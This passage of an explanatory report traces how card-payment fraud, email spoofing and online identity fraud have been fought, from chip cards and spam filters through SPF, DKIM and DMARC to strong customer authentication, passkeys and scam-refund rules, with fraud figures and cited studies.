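| Lost or stolen, single-message | 1.1 | About 1.6 | Less than 1 |

Counterfeit fraud fell by almost half on single-message networks. On dual-message networks it dropped to 6.6 basis points by 2017 but then rose again, with no overall fall. This contradicts an industry adviser's claim in Digital Transactions that chips had brought the "rapid near-elimination of counterfeit card fraud", at least for these debit cards. The briefing has no figures for credit cards after 2016, so counterfeit fraud may have fallen more on those.

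Hayashi's main explanation for the renewed rise is skimming. A criminal can copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip. When the terminal fails to read the chip, it may accept the stripe instead, a process called *fallback*. The clearest evidence of more skimming comes from 2022 and 2023, after the fraud data end, so Hayashi can only suggest that skimming began to increase earlier.

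Fraud with lost or stolen cards increased because a thief could use a stolen card's genuine chip without a PIN. Dual-message networks continued to accept signatures when they introduced chips, and in 2018 they stopped requiring signatures too. Some single-message networks also began to allow small payments without a PIN.

The liability shift reduced the banks' losses. By 2021, on dual-message networks, shops were losing 7.9 basis points to in-person fraud, compared with 4.3 for banks and 2.5 for customers. The banks' rate had fallen since 2015, while the other two had risen. The increase for customers surprised Hayashi, because their legal protection had not changed. More of them may have reported fraud too late, or banks may have become stricter about refunds, but the data don't show which.

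Britain's transition was also difficult, but PINs halved its losses from lost or stolen cards and identity theft within three years. On American dual-message networks, the fraud rate for lost or stolen cards almost tripled in six years. Both countries had trouble with counterfeiting while terminals still accepted stripes. Anderson and Murdoch had warned American banks in 2014 to expect this until they could turn off fallback to the stripe. The 2015 rule gave banks and shops a reason to install chips, but it did not make them remove the stripe or ask for a PIN.

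Banks also kept their fraud scores, which can still catch a copied stripe or a stolen card. Falcon now covers more than 4 billion cards, according to FICO.

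## 1996 to 2026: from spam filters to sender authentication

A criminal needed a real card's data to copy a payment card, but could forge the sender of an email just by typing someone else's address. Mail providers fought the resulting spam and fraud with blocklists and content filters for years before they could check which domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) had sent a message.

### Why anyone can claim any sender

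Mail servers pass messages to one another using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. Nightingale (2017), in *Email Authentication Mechanisms*, explains that its designers had a small academic network in mind and gave no thought to security. To deliver a message, the sending server supplies:

1. its own name
2. a *return path*, the address to which other servers should report a failed delivery
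3. the recipient's address
4. the message itself, including the "From" line that the recipient sees

The return path is like the return address on an envelope, and the From line is like the letterhead inside. The sender writes both, they don't have to match, and SMTP has no step for checking either. Only the sending computer's IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet, is hard to fake, because the receiving server's replies have to reach that address.

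This freedom has legitimate uses. An assistant may send mail for a manager, and a company may want replies to go to a different address. Klensin (2008), who edited a revision of the SMTP standard, called efforts to stop people from using addresses other than their own "largely misguided" because they would obstruct such uses. Klensin thought real security required the sender to sign each message digitally and the recipient to check the signature.

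The encryption program PGP could already sign email in 1991, before spam became a serious problem. But the sender and recipient both needed suitable software and keys, and few people bothered. Recipients also couldn't refuse unsigned mail, because almost all legitimate mail was unsigned.

### Blocklists of sending computers

Mail providers first blocked spam by IP address. In 1997 the engineer Paul Vixie began distributing the Real-time Blackhole List, a list of addresses used to send spam or help others send it. Other groups soon published their own lists.

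Most blocklists use the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which normally converts a name into an IP address. Suppose a computer at 192.0.2.10 tries to deliver a message. The receiving server reverses the four numbers, adds the name of the blocklist and looks up the result:

10.2.0.192.blocklist.example

If the directory has an entry under that name, the computer is on the list, and the server can refuse the message before receiving its text. The lookup takes a fraction of a second. As with a virus scanner, a provider can adopt a blocklist on its own.

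Another early check compares a computer's name with its address. The receiving server looks up the name registered for the IP address, then looks up the address registered for that name and checks whether it matches the original. *On the Role of Forward-Confirmed reverse DNS in E-mail Authentication*, by Arouna, Fontein and colleagues, traces this idea to a 1996 guide to DNS errors and to anti-spam advice from 1999. A mismatch suggests a carelessly run computer, but a spammer who controls both records can make them match.

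Spammers avoided blocklists by sending from computers that were not listed yet. Many mail servers in the 1990s forwarded mail for anyone, so spammers used them to hide where their mail came from. After server owners stopped this, spammers sent mail from home computers they had infected with malware. Blocklists also caused false positives, because listing a provider's mail server blocked mail from every honest customer who used it.

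### Graham's statistical filter

Other filters examined the text. Programmers wrote rules for typical features of spam, such as a subject line in capitals. The programmer Paul Graham spent six months on such rules. He reports in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his other mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules produced more false positives.

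Graham then let a program learn from his own mail. He gave it about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and it calculated a spam probability for each word:

word probability = s / (s + 2h)

Graham estimated the probability that a message containing a given word was spam as s/(s + 2h), where s is the number of times the word occurs per spam message and h is the number of times it occurs per legitimate message. If a word occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate ones, s is 0.05, h is 0.0025 and the probability is 0.05/0.055, or about 0.91. Graham doubled h to reduce false positives, which he considered far worse than missed spam. He also kept every word's probability between 0.01 and 0.99 so that no single word could determine whether a message was classified as spam.

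When a new message arrives, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = p₁p₂…pₙ / (p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ))

For a message with only three such words, scored 0.99, 0.95 and 0.2, the calculation is:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.1881

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0004

P = 0.1881 / (0.1881 + 0.0004) ≈ 0.998

Graham's filter treated anything above 0.9 as spam, so it would catch this message despite the one innocent word.

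The formula assumes that half of all mail is spam. If only one message in ten were spam, the same three words would give a score of about 0.981. The formula also treats each word as independent evidence, although spam that contains "click" is probably more likely to contain "unsubscribe". Counting related words separately pushes scores towards 0 or 1, and Graham found that few of his messages scored in between.

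The filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and produced no false positives. Graham had tested it only on his own mail, but he wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own messages. He wrote about the programming language Lisp, so the word "Lisp" worked almost like a password for reaching him, and a spammer could not know which words would work for every recipient. One spam message got through because it happened to mention several programming languages and the name of one of his friends.

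Graham thought content filters would do more against spam than any other approach. He argued that spammers could get around every other barrier but had to deliver their message. If they disguised a rude word by replacing a letter with a digit, the filter would soon learn to treat the disguised word as an even stronger sign of spam. He also hoped that good filters would make spam unprofitable, so that spammers would give up.

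Filters did not end spam, because sending it cost almost nothing. Paul Graham put the response rate at no more than 15 per million messages. A spammer could make up for a filter that stopped 99% of messages by sending a hundred times as many. Arouna and colleagues cite figures showing that spam still made up 80% of email in 2011, though its share had fallen below 50% by 2023.

### SPF checks the sending server

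By 2003, engineers were combining several earlier proposals into the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which lets the owner of a domain list the computers allowed to send its mail:

1. The owner publishes the list in DNS.
2. A computer connects to a mail server and gives a return path at that domain.
3. The mail server looks up the domain's list.
4. If the computer's IP address is on the list, the message passes. If not, the receiving provider decides whether to refuse it, treat it as suspicious or ignore the result.

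Nightingale gives an example from a test system at NIST. Shortened slightly, the record is:

v=spf1 ip4:129.6.100.200 -all

Mail from 129.6.100.200 passes. Mail from any other address, such as 1.2.3.4, matches "-all" and fails.

SPF was easy to set up, but it checks only the return path, which most people never see. A criminal could put their own domain in the return path, pass the check and still write a bank's address in the From line.

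Forwarding causes the opposite problem. Suppose a bank emails a customer's alumni address, and the university forwards the message to the customer's Gmail. Gmail receives it from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list, so a genuine message fails. The university could avoid this by putting its own domain in the return path, but every forwarding service would have to make the same change.

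### The failed attempt at a common standard

In June 2004 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, advised Congress against a national "do not email" list modelled on the one for telephone sales. Spammers who hid their identity could ignore the list with little risk, and might use it as a directory of working addresses. The agency had questioned seven internet providers that controlled more than half of the market for consumer email accounts and hired three computer scientists. It concluded that the first step was to stop senders from falsifying where their mail came from.

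The agency expected authentication to help both filters and the police. It planned a conference that autumn to encourage companies to test and adopt an authentication system. According to Levine (2004), an email specialist, the agency's report also recommended that the government impose a standard if the industry failed to produce one.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the internet's technical standards, already had a group called MARID working on this. MARID planned to submit a standard in August 2004, but the IETF closed the group on 22 September.

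Its members could not agree which sender address to check. Hardie (2004), the IETF official responsible for the group, explained the disagreement in an email two weeks later. One side wanted to check an address connected to what the recipient sees, because checking a hidden address would not stop a criminal from showing the recipient a false one. The other side wanted to check the return path, because a server could then refuse a forged message before receiving its text. Attempts to choose one method or to support both failed.

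Patents made the dispute worse. Microsoft supported the first approach in a proposal called Sender ID. The IETF's *History for IPR disclosure* (2004) records Microsoft's statement that it had applied for patents that probably covered the method. Microsoft offered a licence, but eWeek's *Internet Task Force Shuts Down Anti Spam Working Group* reports that open-source developers found its terms incompatible with their own licences. This mattered because much of the world's mail ran on open-source software.

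Hardie saw the patent dispute as a symptom of the disagreement. If the members had strongly agreed on a method, he argued, they would have looked for a way around the patents or accepted the licence. Instead, opponents of Sender ID used the patents as a reason to choose the other approach.

Forwarded mail caused problems for both designs. Forwarders would have to change the return path under SPF, or add a line naming themselves under Sender ID. The official notice, IESG's *WG Action* (2004), doesn't mention forwarding but says that each method had trade-offs and that neither was clearly better on the available data. It recommends trying several methods and reviewing the results.

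In 2004 the experts had working designs but did not know which one was best. This is evidence against calling the whole delay a mistake, though waiting left senders and providers without a single standard to adopt.

### DKIM signs the message

Yahoo and Cisco had each developed a way to sign messages, and they merged their designs into DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), which the IETF published in 2007. Unlike PGP, DKIM works between mail servers, so the people writing and reading the messages don't need keys or special software:

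1. The sender's mail server calculates a digital signature from the text and selected header lines, such as the From line and the subject, using a secret key.
2. It adds the signature to the message, along with the name of the signing domain and a label for the key.
3. The receiving server uses the domain and label to find the public key in DNS.
4. It uses this key to check the signature.

A DKIM signature remains valid after ordinary forwarding because it doesn't depend on which computer delivers the message. But it becomes invalid if anyone changes the signed text, even by adding a line at the bottom.

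DKIM alone doesn't stop forgery either. A criminal can sign a message with their own domain and put a bank's address in the From line, or leave out the signature. The receiving server can't tell whether the bank normally signs its mail, so it can't treat a missing signature as evidence of forgery. In 2009 the IETF published an addition to DKIM that let domains announce their signing practices, but according to *Authentication*, a history by the email consultancy Word to the Wise, it went unused and was later abandoned.

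### DMARC checks the visible sender

In 2012 a group of companies that included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and PayPal published a solution called DMARC, short for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance. It connects SPF and DKIM to the address that the recipient sees. A message passes if at least one of these is true:

- SPF passes, and the domain in the return path matches the domain in the From line.
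- DKIM passes, and the signing domain matches the domain in the From line.

This match is called *alignment*. Under the usual "relaxed" setting, the two domains only need to belong to the same organisation, so mail signed by news.bank.example can show bank.example as its sender. Under the "strict" setting, they must be identical.

The following messages all show bank.example in the From line:

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
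|---|---|---|---|
| Sent directly by the bank | Passes for bank.example | Passes for bank.example | Pass |
| Sent by a criminal who authenticates their own domain | Passes for criminal.example | Passes for criminal.example | Fail |
| Sent by the bank and forwarded by a university | Fails | Passes for bank.example | Pass |
| Sent by a bank employee to a mailing list that adds a footer | Passes for list.example | Fails | Fail |

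The domain's owner also publishes a policy in DNS for messages that fail, though receivers don't have to follow it. The owner can ask for no special treatment ("none"), ask receivers to treat the messages as suspicious, usually by putting them in the spam folder ("quarantine"), or ask receivers to refuse them ("reject").

DMARC also lets owners ask for regular reports on mail that uses their domain. Owners can use these reports to find both forgeries and legitimate mail that fails DMARC's checks. A large company might discover that an outside firm sends its invoices without a matching signature. Owners can start with a policy of "none", fix these problems and only then ask receivers to block mail that fails.

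### Yahoo's policy and the damage to mailing lists

In April 2014 Yahoo changed the policy for yahoo.com to "reject". Criminals had been using stolen address books to send forged messages from Yahoo users to their friends, and the new policy let other providers block them. AOL did the same later that month.

The change also blocked genuine messages. When a Yahoo user wrote to a mailing list, the list's server often added a footer or put the list's name in the subject line, which invalidated Yahoo's signature. The server used its own return path, so SPF passed for the list's domain but not for yahoo.com. Providers that followed Yahoo's policy then rejected the message.

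If Gmail refused a Yahoo user's messages to a list, the list's software could mark its Gmail subscribers' addresses as invalid and unsubscribe them, even though those subscribers had nothing to do with Yahoo. Yahoo benefited from fewer forgeries, but much of the harm fell on list operators and their subscribers. Klensin had warned of a similar harm.

Mailing lists adapted by changing the From line. Some replaced the author's address with the list's own. Others turned an address such as bob@example.com into bob=example.com@user.somelist.example, so that replies could still reach the author. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), calls these workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established.

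Engineers have tried to find a better method. In the Authenticated Received Chain protocol, a forwarder records whether a message passed authentication checks on arrival and signs this record, but the next server still has to decide whether to trust the forwarder. According to Herr and Levine, no such method is in wide use.

Under the current standard, domains should not use "reject" if their users might write to mailing lists, and receivers must not refuse a message because of that policy alone. Herr and Levine doubt that this advice will change anyone's behaviour.

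### Slow adoption without a requirement

*The Evolution of DNS-based Email Authentication* (Tatang, Zettl and Holz, 2021) measured the adoption of SPF and DMARC by looking up the public records of many domains every month from December 2018 to May 2020, and compared the results with surveys from 2015. The first three rows below show the share of domains with valid records on one of the study's lists, the million most popular websites as ranked by the company Alexa. The last two rows come from Arouna and colleagues, who cite a survey by Czybik and colleagues and also counted records themselves.

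| Date | Sample | SPF | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2015 | Alexa's top million | 40% | 1% |
| December 2018 | Alexa's top million | 46% | 7% |
| May 2020 | Alexa's top million | 50% | 11% |
| 2023 | 12 million popular domains | 56.5% | Not given |
| February 2025 | 298.1 million registered domains | 42% | Not given |

The lower figure for 2025 doesn't mean that adoption fell, because this sample includes many obscure and unused domains, and popular domains adopt authentication more often. Almost 90% of Alexa's top 100 had an SPF record in 2020. DKIM is harder to measure because a researcher has to guess the label of each domain's key, but Tatang and colleagues found keys for at least 11% of domains in 2019.

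Publishing an authentication record doesn't always protect a domain. In May 2020, 69% of domains with a valid DMARC record had a policy of "none". Some SPF records allowed huge numbers of computers to send mail, and 11 covered every IP address on the internet.

The work involved was one reason for caution. In SIDN's *An interview with Tim Draegen, co-inventor of the DMARC standard* (2015), Draegen said that a young company like Facebook could set up DMARC within a week, but a bank formed by thirty years of mergers might have to change systems that nobody had touched for a decade. Word to the Wise estimates that a complex organisation may need months, and years of total staff time, before it can safely ask receivers to block mail that fails DMARC checks. If it overlooks even one legitimate source of its mail, receivers could block messages from that source.

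Draegen also found that security arguments did little to persuade internet providers. They were more interested in saving money, which they could do by delivering mail from known, authenticated domains quickly and spending their effort on the rest.

Government orders worked much faster. In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to adopt DMARC with a "reject" policy within a year. About 20% of federal domains had DMARC records then, and 74% had them by the deadline. Tatang and colleagues also found high adoption among British government domains, which were under a similar order, but only small improvements in the European Union, which recommended DMARC without requiring it. The technology was the same, so this is fairly strong evidence that many organisations could have adopted it earlier if they'd had a reason to.

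### The rules for bulk senders

Google and Yahoo gave ordinary companies such a reason. In October 2023 they announced that from February 2024, anyone sending them large amounts of mail would have to meet new requirements. Google applied its full rules to senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders had to:

- use both SPF and DKIM
- publish a DMARC policy, although "none" was enough
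- make sure that the domain in the From line matched the one authenticated by SPF or DKIM
- let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click
- keep the share of messages that users reported as spam below 0.3%

Google introduced the penalties gradually. It first delayed some messages that broke the rules, then began rejecting a portion of them in April 2024 and became stricter in November 2025.

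Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with similar authentication rules for domains sending more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail. It had first planned to send failing messages to the junk folder but decided to reject them instead.

The rules worked a little like the liability shift for card payments. A shop that didn't authenticate its email had previously left other people to deal with mail forged in its name, but now its own receipts and advertisements might not arrive. The providers could enforce the rules because few companies can risk losing contact with every customer who uses Gmail, Yahoo or Outlook.

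Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% drop. The drop shows that many senders complied, but it doesn't measure how much fraud the rules prevented. Some of it must have come from honest companies correcting their settings, and some spammers may have started to authenticate.

The latest survey, Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, also found widespread adoption. On 14 August 2026, 58.1% of 99,300 popular domains had a DMARC record. Of these, 64.0%, or about 37% of all the domains, used it to ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that failed DMARC checks. Chenard runs a company that sells email authentication services, but anyone can check the underlying records.

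These figures are much higher than those from 2020, although the sample is smaller and contains more popular domains, which would raise the result anyway. The share of DMARC users asking for failures to be blocked roughly doubled, from 31% to 64%. The bulk-sender rules can't fully explain this, because they accept a policy of "none". Some companies may have published a record to satisfy the rules, used the reports to repair their mail and then chosen a stricter policy. Others did the minimum, and about a fifth of the domains with DMARC had no address for receiving the regular reports. If such a domain also has a policy of "none", its owner hasn't asked anyone to block forgeries and won't get regular reports about them.

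DMARC became an official internet standard only after these rules. The IETF had published it in 2015 for information only, not as a standard. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that a revised version joined the standards track on 20 May 2026. Among other changes, domain owners can now set a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist, such as a "refunds" subdomain that a criminal invents under a bank's real domain.

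### Spammers can authenticate too

Barry Shein, who founded one of the first commercial internet providers, recalls questioning another speaker who had described the new authentication methods at the 2003 MIT Spam Conference (Shein, 2025). He asked whether criminals would simply learn to authenticate their mail, so that recipients could be certain only that it came from "Phishing R Us, Inc". By his account, the speaker agreed that they would, but said that the industry would also develop reputation systems.

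The objection is correct, because anyone can register a domain, publish an SPF record and sign messages. Nightingale had already noticed spammers publishing SPF records that ended in "+all", which lets mail from any computer pass the SPF check.

Spammers were slow to sign their mail, however. Tatang and colleagues found DKIM signatures on only about 2% of the 1.23 million spam messages in an archive covering 2009 to 2019. The archive may not be typical, and spammers had little need to authenticate while providers accepted unsigned mail. The bulk-sender rules have since given them a reason to sign.

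Authentication is still useful because it lets a mail provider base a domain's reputation on mail the domain actually sent. If criminals can forge a bank's domain, a provider can't safely trust mail bearing that domain, however well the bank behaves. Once the provider can tell genuine mail from forgeries, it can record how recipients respond to the genuine mail and treat future messages accordingly. Google's 0.3% limit on spam reports is a simple reputation test.

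Shein complained that the promised reputation systems had never received the serious investment that credit scoring had. The complaint is too pessimistic about the largest providers, which keep detailed reputations for the domains and computers that send them mail. But each provider keeps its own records, and a small one has far fewer messages to base them on than Gmail does.

Reputation also has limits. A spammer can abandon a domain and register another for a few dollars. Providers can distrust new domains, but this makes it harder for honest new businesses to reach their customers. Spam also comes from large senders that are hard to block. Howe (2025), who runs mail servers, received more spam directly from the network of the software company Salesforce than from anywhere else. Blocking the whole network would also stop mail that people want from Salesforce's other customers.

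### What filters still do

Mail providers now use authentication as one of many inputs to a filter. Arouna and colleagues sent mail to ten providers from a computer whose name and address did not match. Every provider checked for the mismatch, but eight still delivered the messages. When a message fails DMARC, Herr and Levine expect receivers to consider its content and the domain's usual sending pattern.

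Filters also have to deal with fraud that authentication can't stop. Besides using lookalike domains, a criminal can write "Your Bank" as the *display name*, which many mail programs show instead of the full address, and send the message from an unrelated domain that passes every check. If a criminal steals the password to a real account, the provider's own server will sign the fraudulent mail.

A spam filter can examine a message's wording, links and attachments, compare the message with the sender's earlier mail, and learn from messages that users report as spam. Google said in 2023 that Gmail's filters blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day.

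## 2001 to 2026: from fraud scores to verified identity online

An online shop needs to know whether the person typing in a card number is the card's owner, and the card's chip can't help with this. Shops have faced this problem since the 1970s, when they began to take card payments by post and telephone. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Protecting E-Commerce Systems* explains that banks used the expiry date as a kind of password and insisted that shops deliver to the cardholder's address. Banks also made shops bear the full risk. If a customer disputed a remote payment, the bank took the money back from the shop and charged it a handling fee.

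Online shops inherited these rules. They had good reason to want better proof of who was paying, but they depended on the banks to give customers a way to provide it, and the banks had less to lose.

### Did American fraud move online?

Murdoch and Anderson (2010) report in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* that after Britain introduced chip cards, fraud shifted to remote payments, which accounted for more than half of all card fraud by 2008. In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) tested whether American debit card fraud shifted the same way after chips arrived in 2015.

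| Fraud rate on remote payments, in basis points | Dual-message networks | Single-message networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | Rose from 14.3 to 16.9 | Rose from 2.1 to 8.5 |
| 2015 to 2017 | Rose by less than 2 | Rose by less than 3 |
| 2017 to 2019 | Rose by slightly more than 2 | Fell |

Remote fraud rates rose faster in the two years before 2015 than afterwards, the opposite of what we would expect if chips had driven criminals online. Hayashi suggests that criminals had little reason to move online while they could still copy stripes and use stolen cards without a PIN. American shops and banks had also adopted several defences against remote fraud by 2015, whereas other countries had introduced chips when online shopping was still small.

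Even at a steady fraud rate, losses grow with the value of payments, and remote payments on dual-message networks grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. The rates have risen again since then. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026) found that both U.S. rates were higher in 2023 than the rates for all cards in Australia (19.2 basis points) and the European Economic Area (10.3 basis points).

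### Why SET failed

Visa and MasterCard had released a strong defence for online payments in 1997, called Secure Electronic Transaction (SET). Jarupunphol and Mitchell, in *The Future of SET*, describe how it worked:

1. The customer's computer encrypts the order so that only the shop can read it, and the card details so that only the shop's bank can read them.
2. It signs both with the customer's secret key.
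3. The shop reads the order and forwards the encrypted card details to its bank.
4. The bank asks the card's issuer to approve the payment and tells the shop the result.

Neither a dishonest shop nor a criminal who broke into a shop's computer could steal the card number. Someone who had only the number could not produce the signature.

But every customer needed special software, a pair of keys and a certificate from their bank, and could shop only from the computer that held them. Shops had to buy software too, and products from different companies did not always work together. Most shops instead used SSL, the encryption already built into web browsers. SSL hid the card number on its way to the shop but did not show who had sent it.

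Banks and shops also waited for each other. Natasha David reported in *Get ready, SET, wait* that three of Australia's four biggest banks would not support SET until more customers asked for it, while shops said that customers would not ask until the banks supported it.

SET already offered shops a liability shift, because banks treated a SET payment as if the card had been present. This was not enough for SET to succeed, because customers had to do much of the work and were already protected against most fraud losses. Jarupunphol and Mitchell still thought SET could succeed if chip cards supplied the keys and people bought card readers for their computers, but few people bought the readers.

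### How 3-D Secure spread

Visa's next system, 3-D Secure, required much less of customers. When someone paid online, they entered a password in a form from their bank, which told the shop whether the password was correct. Shops that used the system bore less of the loss from disputed payments. By 2010, Visa's version alone had 250 million users.

Murdoch and Anderson thought that 3-D Secure succeeded because of this liability shift, despite its poor design. Better-designed login systems, such as OpenID, had no agreement about who would pay for mistakes, and few companies would rely on another company's check without such an agreement.

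The form often appeared inside the shop's page without an address bar, so customers could not easily tell whether their bank or a criminal was asking for the password. When one of the two researchers first saw it, he found out which domain it came from and called his bank. The bank told him the site was fraudulent, but the site belonged to the company that ran the checks for many British banks. Some banks let anyone who knew the customer's date of birth choose a new password, although birth dates are easy to find in public records.

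Banks could also pass the losses on to customers. The Royal Bank of Scotland's terms made customers "financially responsible for all uses" of its version. Murdoch and Anderson wanted banks to show the customer the amount and the shop's name and ask for a code that approved only that payment. They also wanted regulators to let banks shift liability to customers only after giving them such technology.

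### Europe requires strong customer authentication

The European Union made a similar check compulsory. Its rules on *strong customer authentication* took effect in September 2019, although regulators extended the deadline for online card payments to the end of 2020. A bank must check at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the resulting code must also depend on the amount and the recipient, so a criminal who intercepts the code for a €20 order can't use it to send €2,000 elsewhere.

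The rules exempt small payments, recurring payments and payments to recipients the customer has already approved, among others. Banks with low fraud rates can also skip the check for remote payments of up to €500 that are scored as low risk. A bank that uses an exemption is liable if the payment was unauthorised.

The latest official figures are for 2024. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) found that within the European Economic Area, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the shop's bank was outside the area, where strong authentication may not be compulsory, the rate was three times as high.

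This comparison is observational, and the two groups of payments differ in other ways. But payments that banks exempted as low risk had a fraud rate of 8 to 9 basis points, about the same as the 9.1 for all remote card payments, when they should have had much less fraud than average. The EBA and ECB suggest that criminals may target payments that are likely to qualify for an exception.

Bank transfers showed the reverse pattern, with more fraud among the authenticated ones. Many exempt transfers were between a customer's own accounts or went through secure company systems, so they gave criminals few opportunities.

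### Identity numbers become passwords

Strong authentication shows that someone controls the phone and password linked to an account, but a criminal may have opened the account in another person's name. To prevent this, the bank must establish who the applicant is, a step called *identity proofing*.

Many American companies long accepted knowledge of a person's Social Security number as proof of identity. The government introduced the number in 1936 to record workers' earnings, and tax offices, banks and employers later used it to tell apart people with the same name. That worked well because everyone had a different number. But the same number can't also prove identity, because every organisation that uses it to find someone's records learns enough to impersonate them.

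Companies tried to verify people's identities by asking about their past, such as a previous address or the size of a loan. Criminals could buy or look up many of the answers. In 2015 the US tax authority discovered that criminals had answered such questions to obtain other people's tax records, and it eventually counted more than 700,000 accounts they might have accessed. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, including dates of birth, which the victims could not change.

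A criminal can also invent a person by combining real and false details, such as a child's Social Security number with a made-up name and birth date. This is called a *synthetic identity*. Applying for a loan in that name may create a credit file for the invented person, even if the lender refuses. The criminal then takes out small loans and repays them on time before borrowing as much as possible and disappearing. A fraud score may miss this because the account looks like a good customer's and there is no cardholder to complain.

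Since 2020, American banks have been able to ask the Social Security Administration, with the applicant's consent, whether a name, Social Security number and birth date belong to the same person. This exposes many synthetic identities, but it doesn't catch someone who uses a real person's complete details.

### Documents, credentials and passkeys

Banks, betting sites and some AI companies now ask new customers to photograph an identity document and then their face. Software looks for signs of forgery and compares the two pictures. This method relies on detection, and criminals have responded with computer-generated faces and programs that feed the app false video in place of the camera's.

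*Cryptographic credentials* don't depend on the document's appearance. The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's details and a digital signature from the issuing government, so a phone can read the chip and check that nobody has changed the details. The bank must still check that the person holding the passport is its owner.

A credential stored in a phone can also reveal only some of its contents. The issuer combines each detail with a random value and calculates a hash:

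hash₁ = hash(random value₁, "date of birth: 4 May 1990")

hash₂ = hash(random value₂, "over 18: yes")

The issuer signs the list of hashes. To buy wine, the owner sends the shop the signed list, the words "over 18: yes" and the second random value. The shop recalculates the second hash and finds it on the list, but it can't work out the date of birth. If the hashes didn't include random values, the shop could hash every possible date until one matched.

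A *passkey* replaces a password. The customer's device creates a separate pair of keys for each website and gives the site the public one. At each login, the site sends a random number and the device signs it:

signature = sign(secret key, website's domain, random number)

A fake bank website can't use a passkey to log in to the real one, because the browser supplies the fake site's domain. Passkeys are therefore a structural defence against phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords. But a passkey only proves that the same account holder has returned.

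| Method | What it shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a document and face | The applicant appears to match the document | The software may accept a forgery or a generated face |
| Cryptographic credential | The issuer confirmed these details | Someone else may be using it, or the issuer may have been deceived |
| Passkey | The login came from a device holding the account's key | The account may be in a false name |

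### New American guidelines and the EU's wallets

In 2025 NIST revised its digital identity guidelines, which US federal agencies follow and many companies copy. The guidelines grade identity proofing and authentication separately, so an account can have a strong login without anyone knowing who owns it. The revision bans knowledge questions for verifying identity and adds defences against forged images and false video. It accepts passkeys that people copy between devices through a cloud account, but not at the highest authentication level, where the secret key must never leave its hardware.

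A 2024 European Union law goes further, requiring every member state to offer its residents a free identity wallet by late December 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds signed credentials, such as an identity card or driving licence, and using it is voluntary.

With the deadline weeks away, the system is not yet in general use. Germany planned to launch its wallet in January 2027, just after the deadline. Italy already lets people keep official documents in a government app, but such apps need certification to count as EU wallets. Banks and other companies that must use strong authentication don't have to accept the wallets until about a year after the deadline, so people who get one now may find few places to use it.

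### When the right person pays a criminal

None of these methods stops a customer who is tricked into sending money to a criminal. Suppose someone poses as a bank's fraud department and persuades a customer to move their savings to a "safe account". The customer logs in with a passkey, sees the correct amount and recipient, and approves the payment, so every check passes and the criminal receives the money.

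Such deception accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent transfers in Europe in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the types of fraud it was designed for, but that deception needs new defences. Banks have had less reason to develop them, because customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers, compared with 38% for cards. The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports that Irish losses from payment fraud grew by more than a quarter in 2025.

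One defence is to check the recipient's name. British banks began introducing these checks, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020, and banks in the euro area had to offer them from October 2025. The customer enters a name and an account number, and the recipient's bank reports whether they match. If a criminal sends a false invoice in a builder's name with a different account number, the customer gets a warning. But the criminal may have an excuse ready for the mismatch. In a romance scam, the victim may know the account holder's real name, so the details match and no warning appears.

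Since October 2024, Britain has also required banks to refund most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim, unless the customer failed to take reasonable care. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Before this, receiving banks had little reason to look for criminals among their own customers.

The regulator commissioned an evaluation of the rule's first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of these scams was 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Banks' other costs increased by £44–56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17–29 million.

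The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. But losses fell most at the banks that previously had the most fraud, and banks said the rule was an important reason for strengthening their controls. Something similar happened when card networks moved losses to shops, except that here much of the investment went into detection, because the customer's identity was never in doubt.

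The figures may be too favourable. Victims of investment scams can take a long time to realise they have been defrauded, so many are missing from the data. Some criminals may also have switched to payments that the rule doesn't cover, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. This helps explain why refunds across all scams reached only 65%, while the regulator reports that banks refunded 88% of the money lost in cases under the rule in its first 18 months (PSR, 2026).

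Guaranteed refunds could also make customers careless, but PSR saw no sign that people had become significantly less cautious. This is weak evidence, because only 24% of consumers had heard of the refund rule. PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the rule's future for December 2026.

### Objections to verified identity

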